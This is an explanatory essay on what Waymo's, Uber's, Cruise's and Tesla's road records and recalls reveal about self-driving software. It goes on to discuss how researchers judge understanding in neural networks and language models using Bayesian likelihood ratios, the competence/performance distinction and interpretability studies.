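A wrong explanation doesn't prove that the system drives poorly either. The path may suit the road even when the text gives the wrong direction, because the part that generates the path may have better information than the text conveys. But after a crash, the same text could mislead investigators about what failed.

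## What the road record of self-driving cars shows

Tests on pictures examine a model by itself, but the road record is evidence about a whole system, including the map, the remote staff and the company's decisions about where its cars may go. Crash rates summarise millions of ordinary miles, while regulators' files describe particular situations that went wrong. Most of the evidence concerns Waymo's cars, because Waymo has driven much further without a human at the wheel than its American competitors and has had to explain its cars' mistakes in public filings.

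### Crash rates compared with human drivers

Waymo claims that its cars have 95% fewer serious crashes and 82% fewer injury-causing crashes than human drivers, according to Potter's *Waymo Is Banned From California Freeways After A Series Of Incidents*. These percentages depend on how the company estimates the number of such crashes human drivers would have had over the same miles. *Comparison of Waymo Rider-Only Crash Rates by Crash Type to Human Benchmarks at 56.7 Million Miles* (Kusano et al., 2025), a peer-reviewed paper by Waymo staff, explains the method.

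Researchers counted Waymo's crashes over the 56.7 million miles its cars had driven without a human driver by the end of January 2025, in Phoenix, San Francisco, Los Angeles and Austin. The crash data came from reports that Waymo must file with NHTSA, and the company supplied the mileage. For comparison, the researchers calculated human crash rates from records for similar vehicles on similar roads in the same areas. They gave more weight to the districts where Waymo cars drive most, and raised the human injury rate to account for crashes not reported to the police.

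Compared with human drivers, Waymo cars had 85% fewer crashes with a suspected serious injury or worse, though that figure is based on only a few crashes. They had 96% fewer injury crashes with other vehicles at intersections. None of the 11 crash types in the study was significantly more common among Waymo cars.

The obvious objection to the comparison is that Waymo employs the people who made it. Other objections concern the human benchmark, which includes drunk, tired and distracted drivers, so a car could beat it and still drive worse than a sober, attentive person. The allowance for unreported crashes is an estimate, and a larger allowance makes Waymo look better. People also drive older cars on average, with fewer safety features.

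Insurance data avoid some of these problems. *Do Autonomous Vehicles Outperform Latest-Generation Human-Driven Vehicles?* (Di Lillo et al., 2024), a study by Waymo and the insurer Swiss Re, compared liability claims for Waymo's cars with those for human drivers. Waymo's cars led to two bodily injury claims over 25.3 million miles, where human drivers would have led to about 26. The reduction was still about 90% when the comparison was with people driving recent models.

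Even with a generous allowance for the objections, differences this large are strong evidence that Waymo's cars injure fewer people than human drivers do on the streets in these studies. They are weaker evidence about how the cars handle ambiguity. A driver who never gets tired, sees in every direction and always stops at red lights would avoid many intersection crashes without interpreting anything subtle. The miles Kusano and colleagues analyzed also predate Waymo's public freeway service, which began in November 2025, so they provide little evidence about how the cars perform on freeways, where Waymo's most serious recent trouble occurred.

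### Why an average says little about rare situations

Suppose human drivers would have had 800 injury crashes over the distance a fleet has driven, and the fleet had 144. That is a reduction of 82%. Suppose the fleet also came across 2,000 closed freeway lanes, drove into 100 of them, and injured somebody once. Its total rises to 145, and the reduction falls to 81.9%. The cars got one closure in twenty wrong, but the average hardly changed. (These are made-up figures.)

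Crash rates leave out mistakes that don't lead to a crash. Waymo reported no collisions from the school-bus fault behind its December 2025 recall, and none from its cars entering closed freeway lanes in October and November 2026.

A better measure would be the share of encounters with a particular kind of scene that the car handles properly. But a perfect score can also mislead if there have been few encounters. If the car fails with probability p each time, and the encounters are independent, the probability of no failures in n encounters is (1 − p)ⁿ. To find the highest failure rate that is still reasonably compatible with a perfect record, we set this equal to 5%:

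(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05, which gives p ≈ 3/n

By the rule of three, 1,000 encounters without a failure let us be 95% confident only that the failure rate is below about 0.3%. At that rate, a fleet that met 1,000 such scenes a day would get about three wrong daily. To show with the same confidence that the rate is below one in 10,000, the fleet would need about 30,000 encounters without a failure.

Kalra and Paddock (2016) applied the same reasoning to deaths in *Driving to Safety*, a report for the research organisation RAND. The death rate for American drivers was then about 1.09 per 100 million miles, so a fleet would have to drive about 275 million miles without a death to show, with 95% confidence, that its rate was no higher. Koopman, who blamed Waymo's management for the trouble during the power cut, has also argued that companies need far more miles before they can claim to save lives.

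The rule's assumptions also fail on real roads, in two ways that have both happened to Waymo. Cars with the same software tend to make the same mistake in the same place, so seven cars passing one set of cones may provide little more information than one. A software update can also change how a car behaves, so earlier encounters may no longer count.

### Stopped school buses

Drivers must remain stopped while a school bus has its stop arm out. NHTSA's *Waymo AV drives around a stopped school bus* (2025) records that the regulator opened an investigation on 17 October 2025 in response to media reports. Claims Journal's *US Opens Probe into Waymo Vehicles Over School Bus Safety Violations* (2026) reports that the Austin school district documented 19 violations and schools in Atlanta recorded six. In one Austin case, the car stopped briefly and then drove on while a student was crossing the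 street.

Waymo explained the fault in its December 2025 recall filing with NHTSA. A car stopped or slowed for the school bus, but a feature meant to keep it from impeding priority vehicles then made it drive on, because the software determined that it might be in the way of the bus or another such vehicle.

This scene was familiar and its meaning was clear. The cars generally slowed or stopped at first, so failure to see the bus probably doesn't explain the error. The software then misjudged the relation between the car and the bus, since other traffic must stay stopped while a bus is loading children. A test that showed a model a single picture of the bus and asked what to do would probably have missed this fault, because the cars went wrong only after responding correctly at first.

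The feature for keeping out of the way already existed, but it caused this behaviour only after a software release dated 20 August 2025 changed how the cars predict what other road users will do. Waymo deployed the release widely in mid-September, and the first known incident followed on 22 September. Even a perfect record with school buses up to that summer would therefore not have predicted how the cars behaved in the autumn. The case also shows that improving one part of a system can disrupt another part that depends on it.

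By 17 November 2025, Waymo had installed new software on all 3,067 affected cars to make them prioritize staying stopped for a school bus over clearing the way. *Waymo to Issue Recall Over Self-Driving Vehicles Driving Past Stopped School Buses* (Shepardson, 2025) reports that when Waymo announced the recall the following month, it said the updates had "meaningfully improved" performance. *Waymo agrees to software recall to fix illegal school bus passing* (Axios, 2025) adds that the company refused a request from Texas authorities to suspend its service in school districts.

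On 6 November 2026, NHTSA opened a recall query, an inquiry into whether a repair worked, covering 2,895 cars. It said most of the incidents it had identified took place after the repair. Waymo replied that it had received no citations since March, according to Bot Mutiny's *NHTSA Says Most Waymo School Bus Incidents It Counted Came After* (2026). That is some evidence of improvement, but the period includes the summer holidays, and a car can pass a bus without receiving a citation.

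NHTSA's statement doesn't prove the repair made no difference either. Only eight weeks separated the first known incident from the end of the repair, and the period afterwards was much longer. Suppose there were 10 violations in those eight weeks and 15 in the next 24 weeks of school. Most would have happened after the repair, but the weekly rate would have fallen by half. To calculate the real change, we would need the number of stopped buses the cars met in each period, which neither Waymo nor NHTSA has published.

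Some of the later incidents may also have had a different cause. In January 2026, a car in Austin stopped for a school bus, then drove on after a remote assistance agent wrongly told it that the bus's signals were inactive. The repair might not have prevented this even if it worked as designed. The NTSB is investigating another incident in Austin two days later, which involved a bus on a special-needs route. Until the agencies publish the causes, outsiders can't tell whether the old fault persisted or other faults led to the same illegal manoeuvre.

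### Closed freeway lanes

Waymo's cars drove into closed freeway lanes in the spring of 2026 and again in the autumn, after a repair:

| Date in 2026 | What happened | What followed |
|---|---|---|
| 11 and 19 April | Six entries into planned closures in Phoenix, past signs saying the ramps were closed | Temporary limits on freeway driving, until Waymo had improved its cars' information about closures |
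| 18 May | Seven cars drove between cones into closed lanes in the San Francisco Bay Area | New limits, a recall in June, and new software on all the cars by 29 June |
| 1 October to 6 November | Eight incidents in closed lanes | No public restriction until the California order |
| 9 November | Three more incidents | California's restriction on 11 November, a national pause and a second recall |

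The spring entries come from Waymo's filing to NHTSA, and the autumn counts come from *Waymo Issues Two Important Safety Recalls On The Same Day* (Rivers, 2026). On 5 November, three cars drove into a closed section of US Route 101 near Burlingame, south of San Francisco.

The two groups of spring incidents may have differed in how ambiguous the scenes were. In Phoenix, Waymo says that its cars did not recognise the closures and drove past the signs. A ramp closure sign is ordinary and has one sensible reading, so the scene was clear. It would be unfamiliar only if the software had learned from few freeway closures. In the Bay Area, the cars gave too much weight to avoiding other hazards, failed to recognise the closure, or both. The layout there may have been harder to read. One passenger told The Washington Times (2026) that the car "started freaking out" near a merge, where the lanes all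 seemed to run together.

A closed lane often has no moving traffic, while the open lanes are full of fast cars. A system that detects the empty space but gives too little weight to the cones could therefore enter the closed lane to avoid other hazards. Waymo's filing doesn't establish how many of the seven cars did this.

The June software made the cars better at recognising construction zones, gave those zones more weight relative to other hazards, and slowed a car when it detected that it might be in one. Waymo also gave its cars better information about planned closures and made more remote help available to cars that entered one. These last two measures, like the blackout setting Waymo introduced after the power cut, could help even if the onboard software had learned nothing about cones.

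Waymo began to resume freeway driving on 25 June, but by autumn its cars were entering closed lanes again. In KQED's *‘Hazard to Public Safety’*, a spokesperson for the California Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV) said the new incidents came after "prior restrictions and corrective actions" for the incidents of 18 May. The DMV called driverless freeway operation an "imminent hazard to public safety" because workers, vehicles and equipment were in the construction zones. It will lift its restriction on this driving only when Waymo shows that its cars can reliably detect and respond to construction zones, emergency vehicles and other hazards.

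The order applied only in California, but Waymo stopped freeway driving everywhere. The other areas where it had offered freeway rides were Phoenix, Miami and Austin (Aguilar Prieto, 2026, *Waymo pauses all US freeway operations of its self-driving cars*). Waymo told Paoletto (2026, *California bans Waymo on freeways amid "imminent hazard" warning*) that it wanted to evaluate its performance, and stressed that nobody had been hurt on Route 101.

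The second recall covered 4,488 cars. Waymo said that in unusual circumstances a car might enter a closed freeway lane and keep driving in it. Claims Journal's *Waymo Recalls Self-Driving Cars Over Closed Freeway Lanes, Manual Traffic Control* (2026) reported on 23 November that the company was still working on a remedy. A week later, Rivers said the interim solution was to take the cars off the freeway.

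The repair evidently did not solve the whole problem, but it may have solved part of it. Eleven incidents in 40 days would be a poor record if the cars had passed a few hundred closures, but a much better one if they had passed 100,000. Waymo's explanation is also too general to show whether the cars failed to recognise the closures, as in Phoenix, or recognised them and chose wrongly. The June recall covered only the fifth generation of Waymo's system, while the second recall covers the fifth and sixth. Without a breakdown of the incidents by generation, we can't tell whether the June repair failed in the cars that received it or whether the newer generation needed its own repair.

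According to Potter, Waymo called the autumn episodes "largely isolated incidents", but many were clustered, with five entries in Phoenix on one day, seven in the Bay Area on another and three on Route 101. These clusters suggest that some layouts reliably mislead the software. A failure that recurs in the same scene is also easier for the company's engineers to reproduce and repair.

### People directing traffic

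On 6 November 2026, the day after the Route 101 incident, California Highway Patrol officers were running a traffic break, or rolling roadblock, on Interstate 280 in San Francisco. Rivers reports that a Waymo car moved briefly onto the shoulder to get past before the police blocked it. In the video that Potter describes, an officer swerves in front of the car to make it slow down.

A traffic break is unfamiliar to many people, as it once was to Hogan, and a little ambiguous, since a swerving police car could also be chasing somebody or trying to reach a crash. Overtaking on the shoulder would not be sensible in any of these cases. The car should have slowed down even without fully understanding the scene, so it failed at caution as well as interpretation.

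Waymo has not explained publicly why the car tried to pass. The software may have treated the police car as an erratic vehicle and tried to get away from it, which would resemble the faulty ranking of hazards in May. Or it may have recognised the police car but lacked a way to represent a moving roadblock. The June software improved the response to emergency vehicles, but only when a car detected that it might be in a construction zone. If the car on Interstate 280 detected no such zone, the improvement would not have applied.

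The recall on manual traffic control concerned intersections where an officer directs cars by hand. According to Waymo, one of its cars followed an officer's directions, then something briefly hid the officer from view, and a collision followed. Rivers describes the fault as a failure to stay stopped for police hand signals. Waymo finished updating the software on 6 November, about two weeks before it filed the recall.

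By Waymo's account, the car had already responded correctly to the officer, so the gesture was not too ambiguous for it. A human driver told to wait would assume that the order still held if a bus passed in front of the officer. A car needs some way to keep following the instruction when it can no longer detect the officer. From the public account, this car seems to have lacked one in this situation, although Waymo has not said how the software stored the instruction or what the car hit.

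The school-bus fault was similar. In both cases the car first responded safely, then abandoned that response while the reason for it still applied. A bystander who watched only the first few seconds would have seen good evidence that the car understood the situation.

There is too little evidence to say whether the hand-signal repair works. The Interstate 280 incident happened on the day Waymo completed the repair, but it involved a moving roadblock on a freeway, not an officer in an intersection. The incident therefore doesn't show that the repair failed, only that, even if it worked, it would have been too narrow to handle police directions in general.

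### Flooded roads and a hidden child

Standing water is ambiguous because its surface doesn't show how deep it is. NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E026* (2026) describes a fault in which a Waymo car on a higher-speed road detects a flooded lane that may be impassable, and slows down but doesn't stop. The system detected the uncertainty, and slowing down is a reasonable response to a puddle that might be deep, provided the car uses the extra time to determine the depth or to stop. If it drives into the water anyway, it may still lose control, though at a lower speed.

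Waymo first responded by tightening its limits on driving in bad weather and updating the cars' maps, and it completed both by 20 April 2026, according to a letter from NHTSA. Like the freeway pause, these changes protected passengers by keeping the cars away from the difficult scene, so they provided no evidence that the cars could judge water.

A collision is not always a failure of interpretation. On 23 January 2026, a Waymo car struck a child near an elementary school in Santa Monica, California. NHTSA says that the child ran across the street from behind a double-parked SUV, and Waymo reported minor injuries. The car's cameras could not show the child until the child came out from behind the SUV. But it was school drop-off time, and there were other children, a crossing guard and several double-parked cars nearby. A careful driver might have slowed down in case a child ran out.

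The scene was therefore familiar, but the car couldn't see all of it, and the relevant question is whether it was going slowly enough to allow for what was hidden. We can't tell from the collision alone, because even an excellent driver may be unable to stop for someone who appears at the last moment. NHTSA opened an investigation.

### Three earlier cases

On 18 March 2018, in Tempe, Arizona, a self-driving car that Uber was testing struck and killed Elaine Herzberg, the first pedestrian to die in a collision with a self-driving test car. She was pushing a bicycle across a wide road at night, away from any crossing. The National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) found that the sensors had detected her 5.6 seconds before the impact. The software then repeatedly changed her label between vehicle, bicycle and unknown object.

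The label changes mattered so much because, each time, the software discarded her previous positions when predicting where she would go. It could therefore treat someone steadily crossing the road as a newly detected object. It also had no provision for pedestrians crossing outside a crosswalk. The software determined that a crash was imminent 1.2 seconds before impact, but a feature meant to prevent false alarms then delayed emergency braking for one second. The safety driver had been looking at a phone.

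A woman pushing a bicycle is a clear and fairly ordinary sight to a person with a good view, but this system had difficulty with her because its categories did not fit her and it could use only one label at a time. A planner can predict that a moving object is about to enter the lane without classifying it as a bicycle or a pedestrian. Uber later changed the software so that a new label no longer erased an object's history, but the company sold its self-driving division in 2020, so there is little public record of how well the change worked over time.

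On 11 December 2023, a tow truck in Phoenix was pulling a pickup that faced backwards and sat at an angle across two lanes. A Waymo car hit the pickup, and a few minutes later another did too. Nobody was injured. Waymo said its software had wrongly predicted the pickup's movement because the direction the pickup faced persistently differed from the direction the truck was pulling it.

Of these cases, this one comes closest to a purely unfamiliar scene. The pickup was in plain view, and someone who noticed the tow truck would know where it was going. The software apparently relied on the fact that vehicles nearly always move roughly in the direction they point. Waymo updated its fleet by 12 January 2024 and recalled the earlier software the next month. It has reported no widely known similar crash since, which is consistent with a successful repair. But badly towed pickups are so rare that,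 by the rule of three, the lack of another crash is very weak evidence that the repair worked.

Cruise, then owned by General Motors, had a more serious failure in San Francisco on 2 October 2023. A car driven by a human hit a pedestrian and threw her into the path of a Cruise car, which also hit her and stopped. The Cruise car's software wrongly classified the collision as a side impact. The car then tried to pull over as a safety measure, and dragged her about 20 feet while she was trapped underneath.

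A person being thrown in front of the car by another car is extremely unusual, and a collision can leave the sensors with an incomplete view, so the situation may have been both unfamiliar and ambiguous for the car. It became so harmful because the car followed the standard safe response and pulled off the road. After a collision, that is usually better than blocking traffic, but here the car needed to stay where it was until somebody had checked underneath it.

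California's DMV suspended Cruise's driverless permits later that month, partly because, it said, the company had withheld video of the dragging. Cruise recalled 950 cars and updated their software so that they would stay still after certain collisions. General Motors stopped funding the robotaxi business in December 2024, before the updated cars had returned to driverless service on any scale, so the road record cannot show whether the change worked.

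### Tesla's different kind of record

Tesla is harder to compare with Waymo because most of its cars use driver assistance, which requires a human to watch the road and take over if something goes wrong. When such a car gets through a confusing scene safely, the software may have handled it or the human may have intervened. Tesla's crash rate per mile therefore measures how often the software and the driver both fail, and a low rate is poor evidence of how the software would drive alone.

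In 2021, NHTSA also began investigating crashes in which Teslas on Autopilot, an older assistance system, ran into emergency vehicles and other obstacles. A stationary fire engine with flashing lights is easy to see and interpret, although vehicles rarely stand still in a fast lane. In December 2023, Tesla recalled about two million cars. The new software added warnings and checks to keep drivers attentive, so it was mainly meant to improve human supervision. Four months later, after further crashes in cars with the update, NHTSA opened a recall query to examine whether the fix was adequate.

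Tesla's more capable system, Full Self-Driving (Supervised), has drawn investigations over both unfamiliar and ordinary conditions. In October 2024, NHTSA began to examine four crashes in sun glare, fog or dust, one of which killed a pedestrian. Tesla relies on cameras without lidar, and these conditions hide information from them, so the question is whether the system detected the loss of visibility and slowed down enough. That would be evidence about how it handles degraded input more than how it handles ambiguity in the scene itself.

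A year later, NHTSA opened another investigation into Tesla after 58 reports of traffic violations, which included driving through red lights and turning into oncoming lanes. A red light on a clear day is one of the most familiar scenes in driving. Some Tesla drivers said that the car had stopped at the light and then moved off while it was still red, much as Waymo's cars had done at school buses. This similarity doesn't establish a common cause, since the two companies' systems differ and Tesla has not published an explanation as detailed as Waymo's recall filing.

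Tesla also began a small robotaxi service in Austin in June 2025, initially with an employee in the car. Tesla withheld the descriptions of what happened in that year's NHTSA crash reports as confidential, so outsiders could count the crashes but could not tell which involved unfamiliar, ambiguous or mishandled scenes. Several violations in the red-light investigation occurred at the same intersection in Joppatowne, Maryland, and NHTSA said that Tesla had acted to correct the problem there. The correction might help at thousands of other intersections if Tesla changed how its cars interpret traffic lights, but not if it changed only what they do at that one.

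## How much safe behaviour and failure each tell us about understanding

If Tesla's cars have stopped running the red light in Joppatowne, they may interpret traffic lights better, or they may have a special instruction for that intersection. Much of the road record likewise describes behaviour that could have several causes. To use a safe response or a failure as evidence about understanding, we have to compare how likely it would have been if the system understood the situation with how likely it would have been if it didn't.

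### Other explanations of a safe response

Suppose again that a driverless car stops at roadworks, waits until the worker turns and waves, and follows the cones. It could have done this without grasping how the scene hangs together. Its training data may have contained thousands of nearly identical roadworks, or it may brake for anybody close to its lane. Its map may already have shown the closure, or its company may keep it on streets where closures are simple. A remote employee may also have suggested the path. Further observations can count against each of these explanations:

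| Explanation | Observation that would count against it |
|---|---|
| Similar cases in the training data | The car copes with a closure made of barrels and parked vans, in a layout unlike any it learned from |
| Default caution | It goes when the worker waves to it, and stays put when the worker waves to the digger |
| Map or operating limits | It handles a closure that began an hour ago and is on nobody's map |
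| Human help | The log shows no exchange with an agent |

Operating limits can also explain an absence of failures. Waymo limited its cars' freeway driving in April 2026. If the cars had then gone weeks without a failure, that would have been evidence that the limits worked, but hardly any evidence about what the cars understood.

### A worked example

Let G be the claim that the car has a structured grasp of the scene, meaning that its software represents how the worker, the cones and the light bear on one another, and uses this to choose an action. Let E be what we observed. Bayes' rule gives the effect of E on the odds of G:

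odds after = odds before × P(E | G) / P(E | not G)

The fraction on the right is the likelihood ratio. If E is about equally probable whether or not the system understands, the ratio is close to 1 and E barely changes the odds.

Compare two scenes. At ordinary roadworks in a city, almost any sensible design would stop. On a freeway, an officer is waving traffic onto the shoulder to get past a burning lorry, and fast cars are coming up behind. Stopping there is dangerous, and nothing in the training data resembles the scene. The probabilities in this table are illustrative:

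| What the car does | Probability with a grasp | Probability without | Odds multiplied by |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stops at the roadworks | 0.95 | 0.90 | 1.06 |
| Fails to stop at the roadworks | 0.05 | 0.10 | 0.5 |
| Acts correctly on the freeway | 0.8 | 0.2 | 4 |
| Acts wrongly on the freeway | 0.2 | 0.8 | 0.25 |

Someone who starts at even odds should be 51% confident of G after the cautious stop, but 80% after the correct action on the freeway. A failure there would lower their confidence to 20%. A sceptic who starts at 10% would reach 31% after one freeway success and 64% after a second, provided the second scene was different enough to be a separate test.

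A car that brakes for anyone near its lane will do so at every site for the same reason. After it has stopped a few times, we should expect it to keep stopping whether or not it understands anything, so further stops add almost no evidence of understanding. If the stops were independent tests and each multiplied the odds by 1.06, about 26 of them would have the same effect as one freeway success. Because they are not independent, even millions of uneventful miles can add little evidence that a car understands, though they can be strong evidence that it is safe.

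The most debatable number in the table is 0.2, the probability that a car that doesn't understand the scene would still act correctly on the freeway. If shallow cues are often enough in such scenes, the probability might be 0.6, and a success would multiply the odds that the car understands by only 1.3. Two people can watch the same car and reach different conclusions about its understanding because they estimate this probability differently.

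Safe behaviour can also become weaker evidence of understanding over time. Chen and colleagues cite Goodhart's law, the adage that a measure stops being a good measure when it becomes a target. If a company trained its cars on hundreds of examples of burning lorries, the cars would probably respond correctly to one whether or not they understood the scene. They would be safer, but the scene would lose most of its value as a test of understanding.

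### When a failure has another cause

A failure on the freeway is weaker evidence against understanding than the table suggests if the car could have failed for reasons unrelated to what it understood. Firestone (2020), in *Performance vs. competence in human–machine comparisons*, uses the linguist Noam Chomsky's distinction between competence, a system's underlying knowledge, and performance, what the system does when prompted to use that knowledge. For example, a native speaker who says "I swimmed yesterday" still knows the past tense of "swim".

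Psychologists who study infants have used the distinction to correct their own mistakes. Babies drop their favourite toys as though they knew nothing about gravity. But when researchers put on puppet shows in which an object floated without support, the babies stared longer, as if surprised. They probably dropped the toys because of poor motor control.

Removing an obstacle can also confirm that a competence is missing. Chimpanzees do not learn to speak, perhaps because they have the wrong vocal tract, so researchers raised a chimpanzee, Nim Chimpsky, among people who taught him sign language. Nim learned some words and short phrases but never its grammar.

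A driving system has obstacles of its own. Glare may hide the officer from its cameras, its software may need more time than the traffic allows, or the part that interprets the scene may have too little influence on the part that steers. Suppose that in 30% of scenes like the one on the freeway, something hides the officer and the car then fails whatever it would have grasped. The probabilities of failure become:

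with a grasp: 0.3 + 0.7 × 0.2 = 0.44

without one: 0.3 + 0.7 × 0.8 = 0.86

A failure now roughly halves the odds that the car understands (0.44/0.86 ≈ 0.51) instead of dividing them by four. A success still multiplies them by four, because it happens only when the car can detect the officer (0.56/0.14 = 4). If the log shows that the sensors picked up the officer clearly, a failure again divides the odds by four. Investigators who want to know what a crash shows about understanding should therefore check the sensor record first.

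*Anthropocentric bias in language model evaluation* (Millière and Rathkopf, 2024) describes three kinds of obstacle in language models, and each has a counterpart in driving. One is a demand unrelated to the ability under test. For example, models often do worse when asked whether "every child has studied" or "every child have studied" is better English than when researchers compare the probabilities the models give to the two sentences. In driving, the format of a test may also have lowered the score of NVIDIA's Alpamayo-1.5 on questions about cause and effect.

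Failure may also reflect too little computation rather than a lack of understanding, and a self-driving car doesn't always have time for more. One experimental model was asked what was too big when someone making lamps from glow sticks and jars needed larger jars. It favoured "jars" after a few internal steps and the correct answer, "glow sticks", after more steps.

Finally, a system can fail because its mechanisms interfere with each other. One small network had learned a general method for a kind of addition but kept getting new sums wrong while memorised answers competed with that method. Waymo's school-bus fault looks somewhat similar, because one feature overrode a correct stop.

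Anyone determined to defend a system can blame every failure on some obstacle, so these excuses need to be tested. If the obstacle caused the failure, removing it should make the failure disappear. Engineers could replay the recorded scene with a clear view of the officer, or give the software ten seconds instead of a tenth of one. If the system still fails, its case is more like Nim's than like the babies'.

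What a failure under time pressure shows also depends on what the system is supposed to understand. A car that works out what the cones mean ten seconds too late may still know what they mean, but it has not mastered driving past them. This distinction makes no difference to safety, because a car that enters a closed lane puts the workers in the same danger whether or not it understands lane closures.

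Firestone applies the test to a study in which researchers trained nine image networks to judge whether two shapes were the same. All nine stayed at or near chance, though they easily learned to judge whether one shape enclosed another. People find the same-different task trivial. Poor eyesight or a restricted choice of answers could not explain the difference between people and the networks, so Firestone concludes that it is deep. The researchers blamed a basic limit of networks that process a picture in a single forward pass. That may have gone too far, since *Five points to check when comparing visual perception in humans and machines* (Funke, Borowski and colleagues, 2021) reports that visual reasoning tasks might not require feedback mechanisms. The failure is good evidence about the nine networks tested, but much weaker evidence about all networks built in the same general way.

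### The idealised driver

People who infer a lack of understanding from a failure usually assume that a human driver would have known what to do. Buckner (2021), in *Black Boxes or Unflattering Mirrors*, argues that people making such comparisons often overestimate human ability, a bias Buckner calls anthropofabulation. The bias has also appeared in research on apes. In some studies, researchers tested children on a caregiver's lap and chimpanzees with strangers behind a plastic screen, and then attributed the difference in scores to the species.

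Studies of language models have made the same kind of mistake. As Millière and Rathkopf recount, one experiment found that people beat models at matching verbs to subjects in deeply nested sentences, but only the people had received instructions, practice and feedback. When another researcher put a few worked examples in the prompt, the models did at least as well as the people.

*Language Models as Models of Language* (2024) raises the related question of whether we judge people and models consistently. If we dismiss a person's slips as performance errors, we may have to dismiss some of a model's slips too. We should count human slips when we set the standard for models if we think those slips reveal something about human competence.

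For driving, this means measuring what people do in the same scene. When licensed drivers captioned quarter-second clips of traffic gestures, their captions scored only 0.70 out of 1. In January 2026, a Waymo car passed a stopped school bus in Austin, and so did five other vehicles. These results lower the standard a machine would have to meet before we credit it with as much understanding as an ordinary driver, though they don't excuse the cars.

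Buckner also warns about words such as "real" and "genuine". Some critics hold that real learning requires being able to justify what one has learned with formal definitions, which would imply that children don't really learn to walk. Each time a machine meets a standard, a critic can say that only a stricter one shows the genuine ability, so the standard should be set before the test.

Buckner rebuts four criticisms of neural networks, including that they need too much data and that adversarial pictures fool them. But Buckner deliberately leaves open whether networks can transfer what they learn to very different tasks, and whether they can tell causes from correlations. Handling ambiguous and unfamiliar road scenes depends heavily on both abilities, so a defender of driverless cars can't use Buckner's conclusion to explain away failures in those scenes.

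### Tests that work only for people

An inflated view of people can make machines look worse than they are, but *Potemkin Understanding in Large Language Models* (Mancoridis, Vafa and colleagues, 2025) argues that relying on tests designed for people can make machines look better than they are. An examiner can conclude from a few questions that a student understands haiku, because people misunderstand things in a limited number of ways. For example, a student who thinks the lines have five, eight and five syllables will get the definition wrong and write faulty poems to match.

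Mancoridis and colleagues state this formally. An interpretation f of a concept sorts every relevant string x, such as a definition or an example, into valid (1) or invalid (0), and f* is the correct interpretation. A keystone is a smallest set of questions S such that, for any interpretation f that a human might hold,

if f(x) = f*(x) for every x in S, then f = f*

No person who misunderstands the concept can get all of S right, but a model may be able to, because it may misunderstand in ways that no person does. A model that gets all of S right despite misunderstanding the concept has potemkin understanding, named after the fake villages of Russian legend. The keystone is therefore a valid test for models only if their possible misunderstandings match ours.

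A keystone is a test with a high likelihood ratio for people, who almost never pass it without understanding. If a person passes with probability 0.95 when they understand and 0.02 when they don't, a pass multiplies the odds that they understand by about 48. If a model also passes with probability 0.95 when it understands but would still pass half the time when it doesn't, a pass multiplies the odds that it understands by only 1.9.

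The researchers tested for such cases by asking seven models to define 32 concepts from literature, game theory and psychology, and then to use them. The definitions were right 94.2% of the time. When a model had defined a concept correctly, it still failed 40% of the time both at producing an example to specification and at editing one. On yes-or-no questions about whether something was an example, the published failure rate is 0.55 on a scale where random guessing scores 1, so the models got a little over a quarter of these questions wrong. In one case GPT-4o explained the ABAB rhyme scheme correctly, wrote lines that didn't follow it, and then acknowledged that they didn't rhyme.

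The researchers also had each model judge examples it had produced itself. On the same kind of scale, inconsistency averaged 0.22, or about one judgement in nine, and ranged from 0.03 for o3-mini to 0.64 for GPT-4o.

A critical post on the forum LessWrong, *Let's look at another LLMs lack true understanding paper*, objects that the study had no human comparison group. Buckner warns against this omission. Students memorise definitions they can't apply, so a correct definition may not be a keystone even for people. The researchers say only that they checked "qualitatively" that people who understood the concepts wouldn't make the models' mistakes. The post also complains that doubling the error rates makes them look worse. This is fair for the yes-or-no questions, but the post also halves the other two rates, which the paper doesn't describe as doubled. Its author still doubts that people would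 fail as often as the models did, and accepts the result as some evidence of poor generalisation.

Another part of the study is open to Firestone's objection. The researchers had models write new questions on a concept, answer them and grade the answers, and counted every unexpected grade as a misunderstanding. The grades were wrong about 31% of the time, which the paper reports as 0.62 and calls a lower bound. It is a lower bound only if models never misgrade an answer through a slip, and a tired teacher can make such slips despite understanding the concept.

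None of the tested models is newer than early 2025, so the rates are out of date. The argument about keystones doesn't depend on them, and Waymo's record with school buses also illustrates it. An examiner who sees a learner stop for a school bus can reasonably assume that the learner won't set off while the stop arm is still out, so stopping is close to a keystone for human learners. It wasn't one for Waymo's cars, which stopped or slowed and then drove on.

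Millière and Rathkopf might object to using human misunderstandings as the standard at all. They call it mechanistic chauvinism to assume that a machine lacks competence because it solves a problem in an unhuman way. They care whether its method is general, which a table of memorised sums would not be. But the two papers agree that a test designed for people can mislead in either direction when given to a machine, and that researchers have to find out separately what a pass or a failure means.

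### Looking inside the network

If behaviour fits several explanations, it may help to examine the mechanism that produces it. In *Mechanistic Indicators of Understanding in Large Language Models* (2025), Beckmann and Queloz, the philosophers who proposed the Proxy Hypothesis, review findings from this approach. They distinguish three levels of understanding: having concepts, tracking the state of the world, and grasping a principle that unifies many facts.

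Their example of a concept comes from Anthropic's Claude 3 Sonnet. Researchers found a pattern of internal activity that appeared when the input mentioned the Golden Gate Bridge, in several languages and in pictures, and was strongest for that bridge. When they held the pattern at ten times its normal maximum, the model claimed to be the bridge. Changing the pattern changed the output, so the pattern was more than a by-product.

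The second level is more closely connected to driving. Othello-GPT is a small language model that learned the board game Othello from lists of moves, without receiving the rules or a picture of the board. Researchers trained simple programs, called probes, to read its internal numbers, and recovered the state of all 64 squares almost perfectly. When they altered the numbers so that a disc changed colour, the model chose moves that were legal only on the altered board, which a list of memorised games would not explain.

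At the third level, a small network learned to add numbers that wrap round at 113, as hours wrap round at 12. At first it memorised the examples. After about 10,000 passes through them, it became almost perfect on sums that were not among the examples. Researchers found that it could do this because it had converted the numbers into angles and was adding rotations.

Evidence of this kind can separate explanations that predict the same behaviour, but it can show that a mechanism exists without showing that the system always relies on it. Othello-GPT seemed to depend less on its internal representation of the board near the end of a game, when simpler rules of thumb were enough. Beckmann and Queloz conclude that models mix sophisticated mechanisms with crude ones, so it is useful to ask which mechanism performs a given task. The taxi-route model also combined an accurate map of Manhattan with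 weak tracking of its own position.

These results show what good evidence about driving systems would look like, but provide little of it. Beckmann and Queloz compare the Othello model to the biologist's fruit fly. Othello has 64 squares, three possible states for each and no hidden information, while streets are open-ended and sensor data are noisy. To repeat the experiment on a car, researchers would need to find a pattern in its network that represents "this lane is closed", check that it appears for cones, barrels and parked vans alike, and then switch it on in an open lane to see whether the car moves over. A positive result would apply only to that network, which the rest of the car's software might override. Outsiders also can't run the experiment on a commercial system without the company's cooperation.

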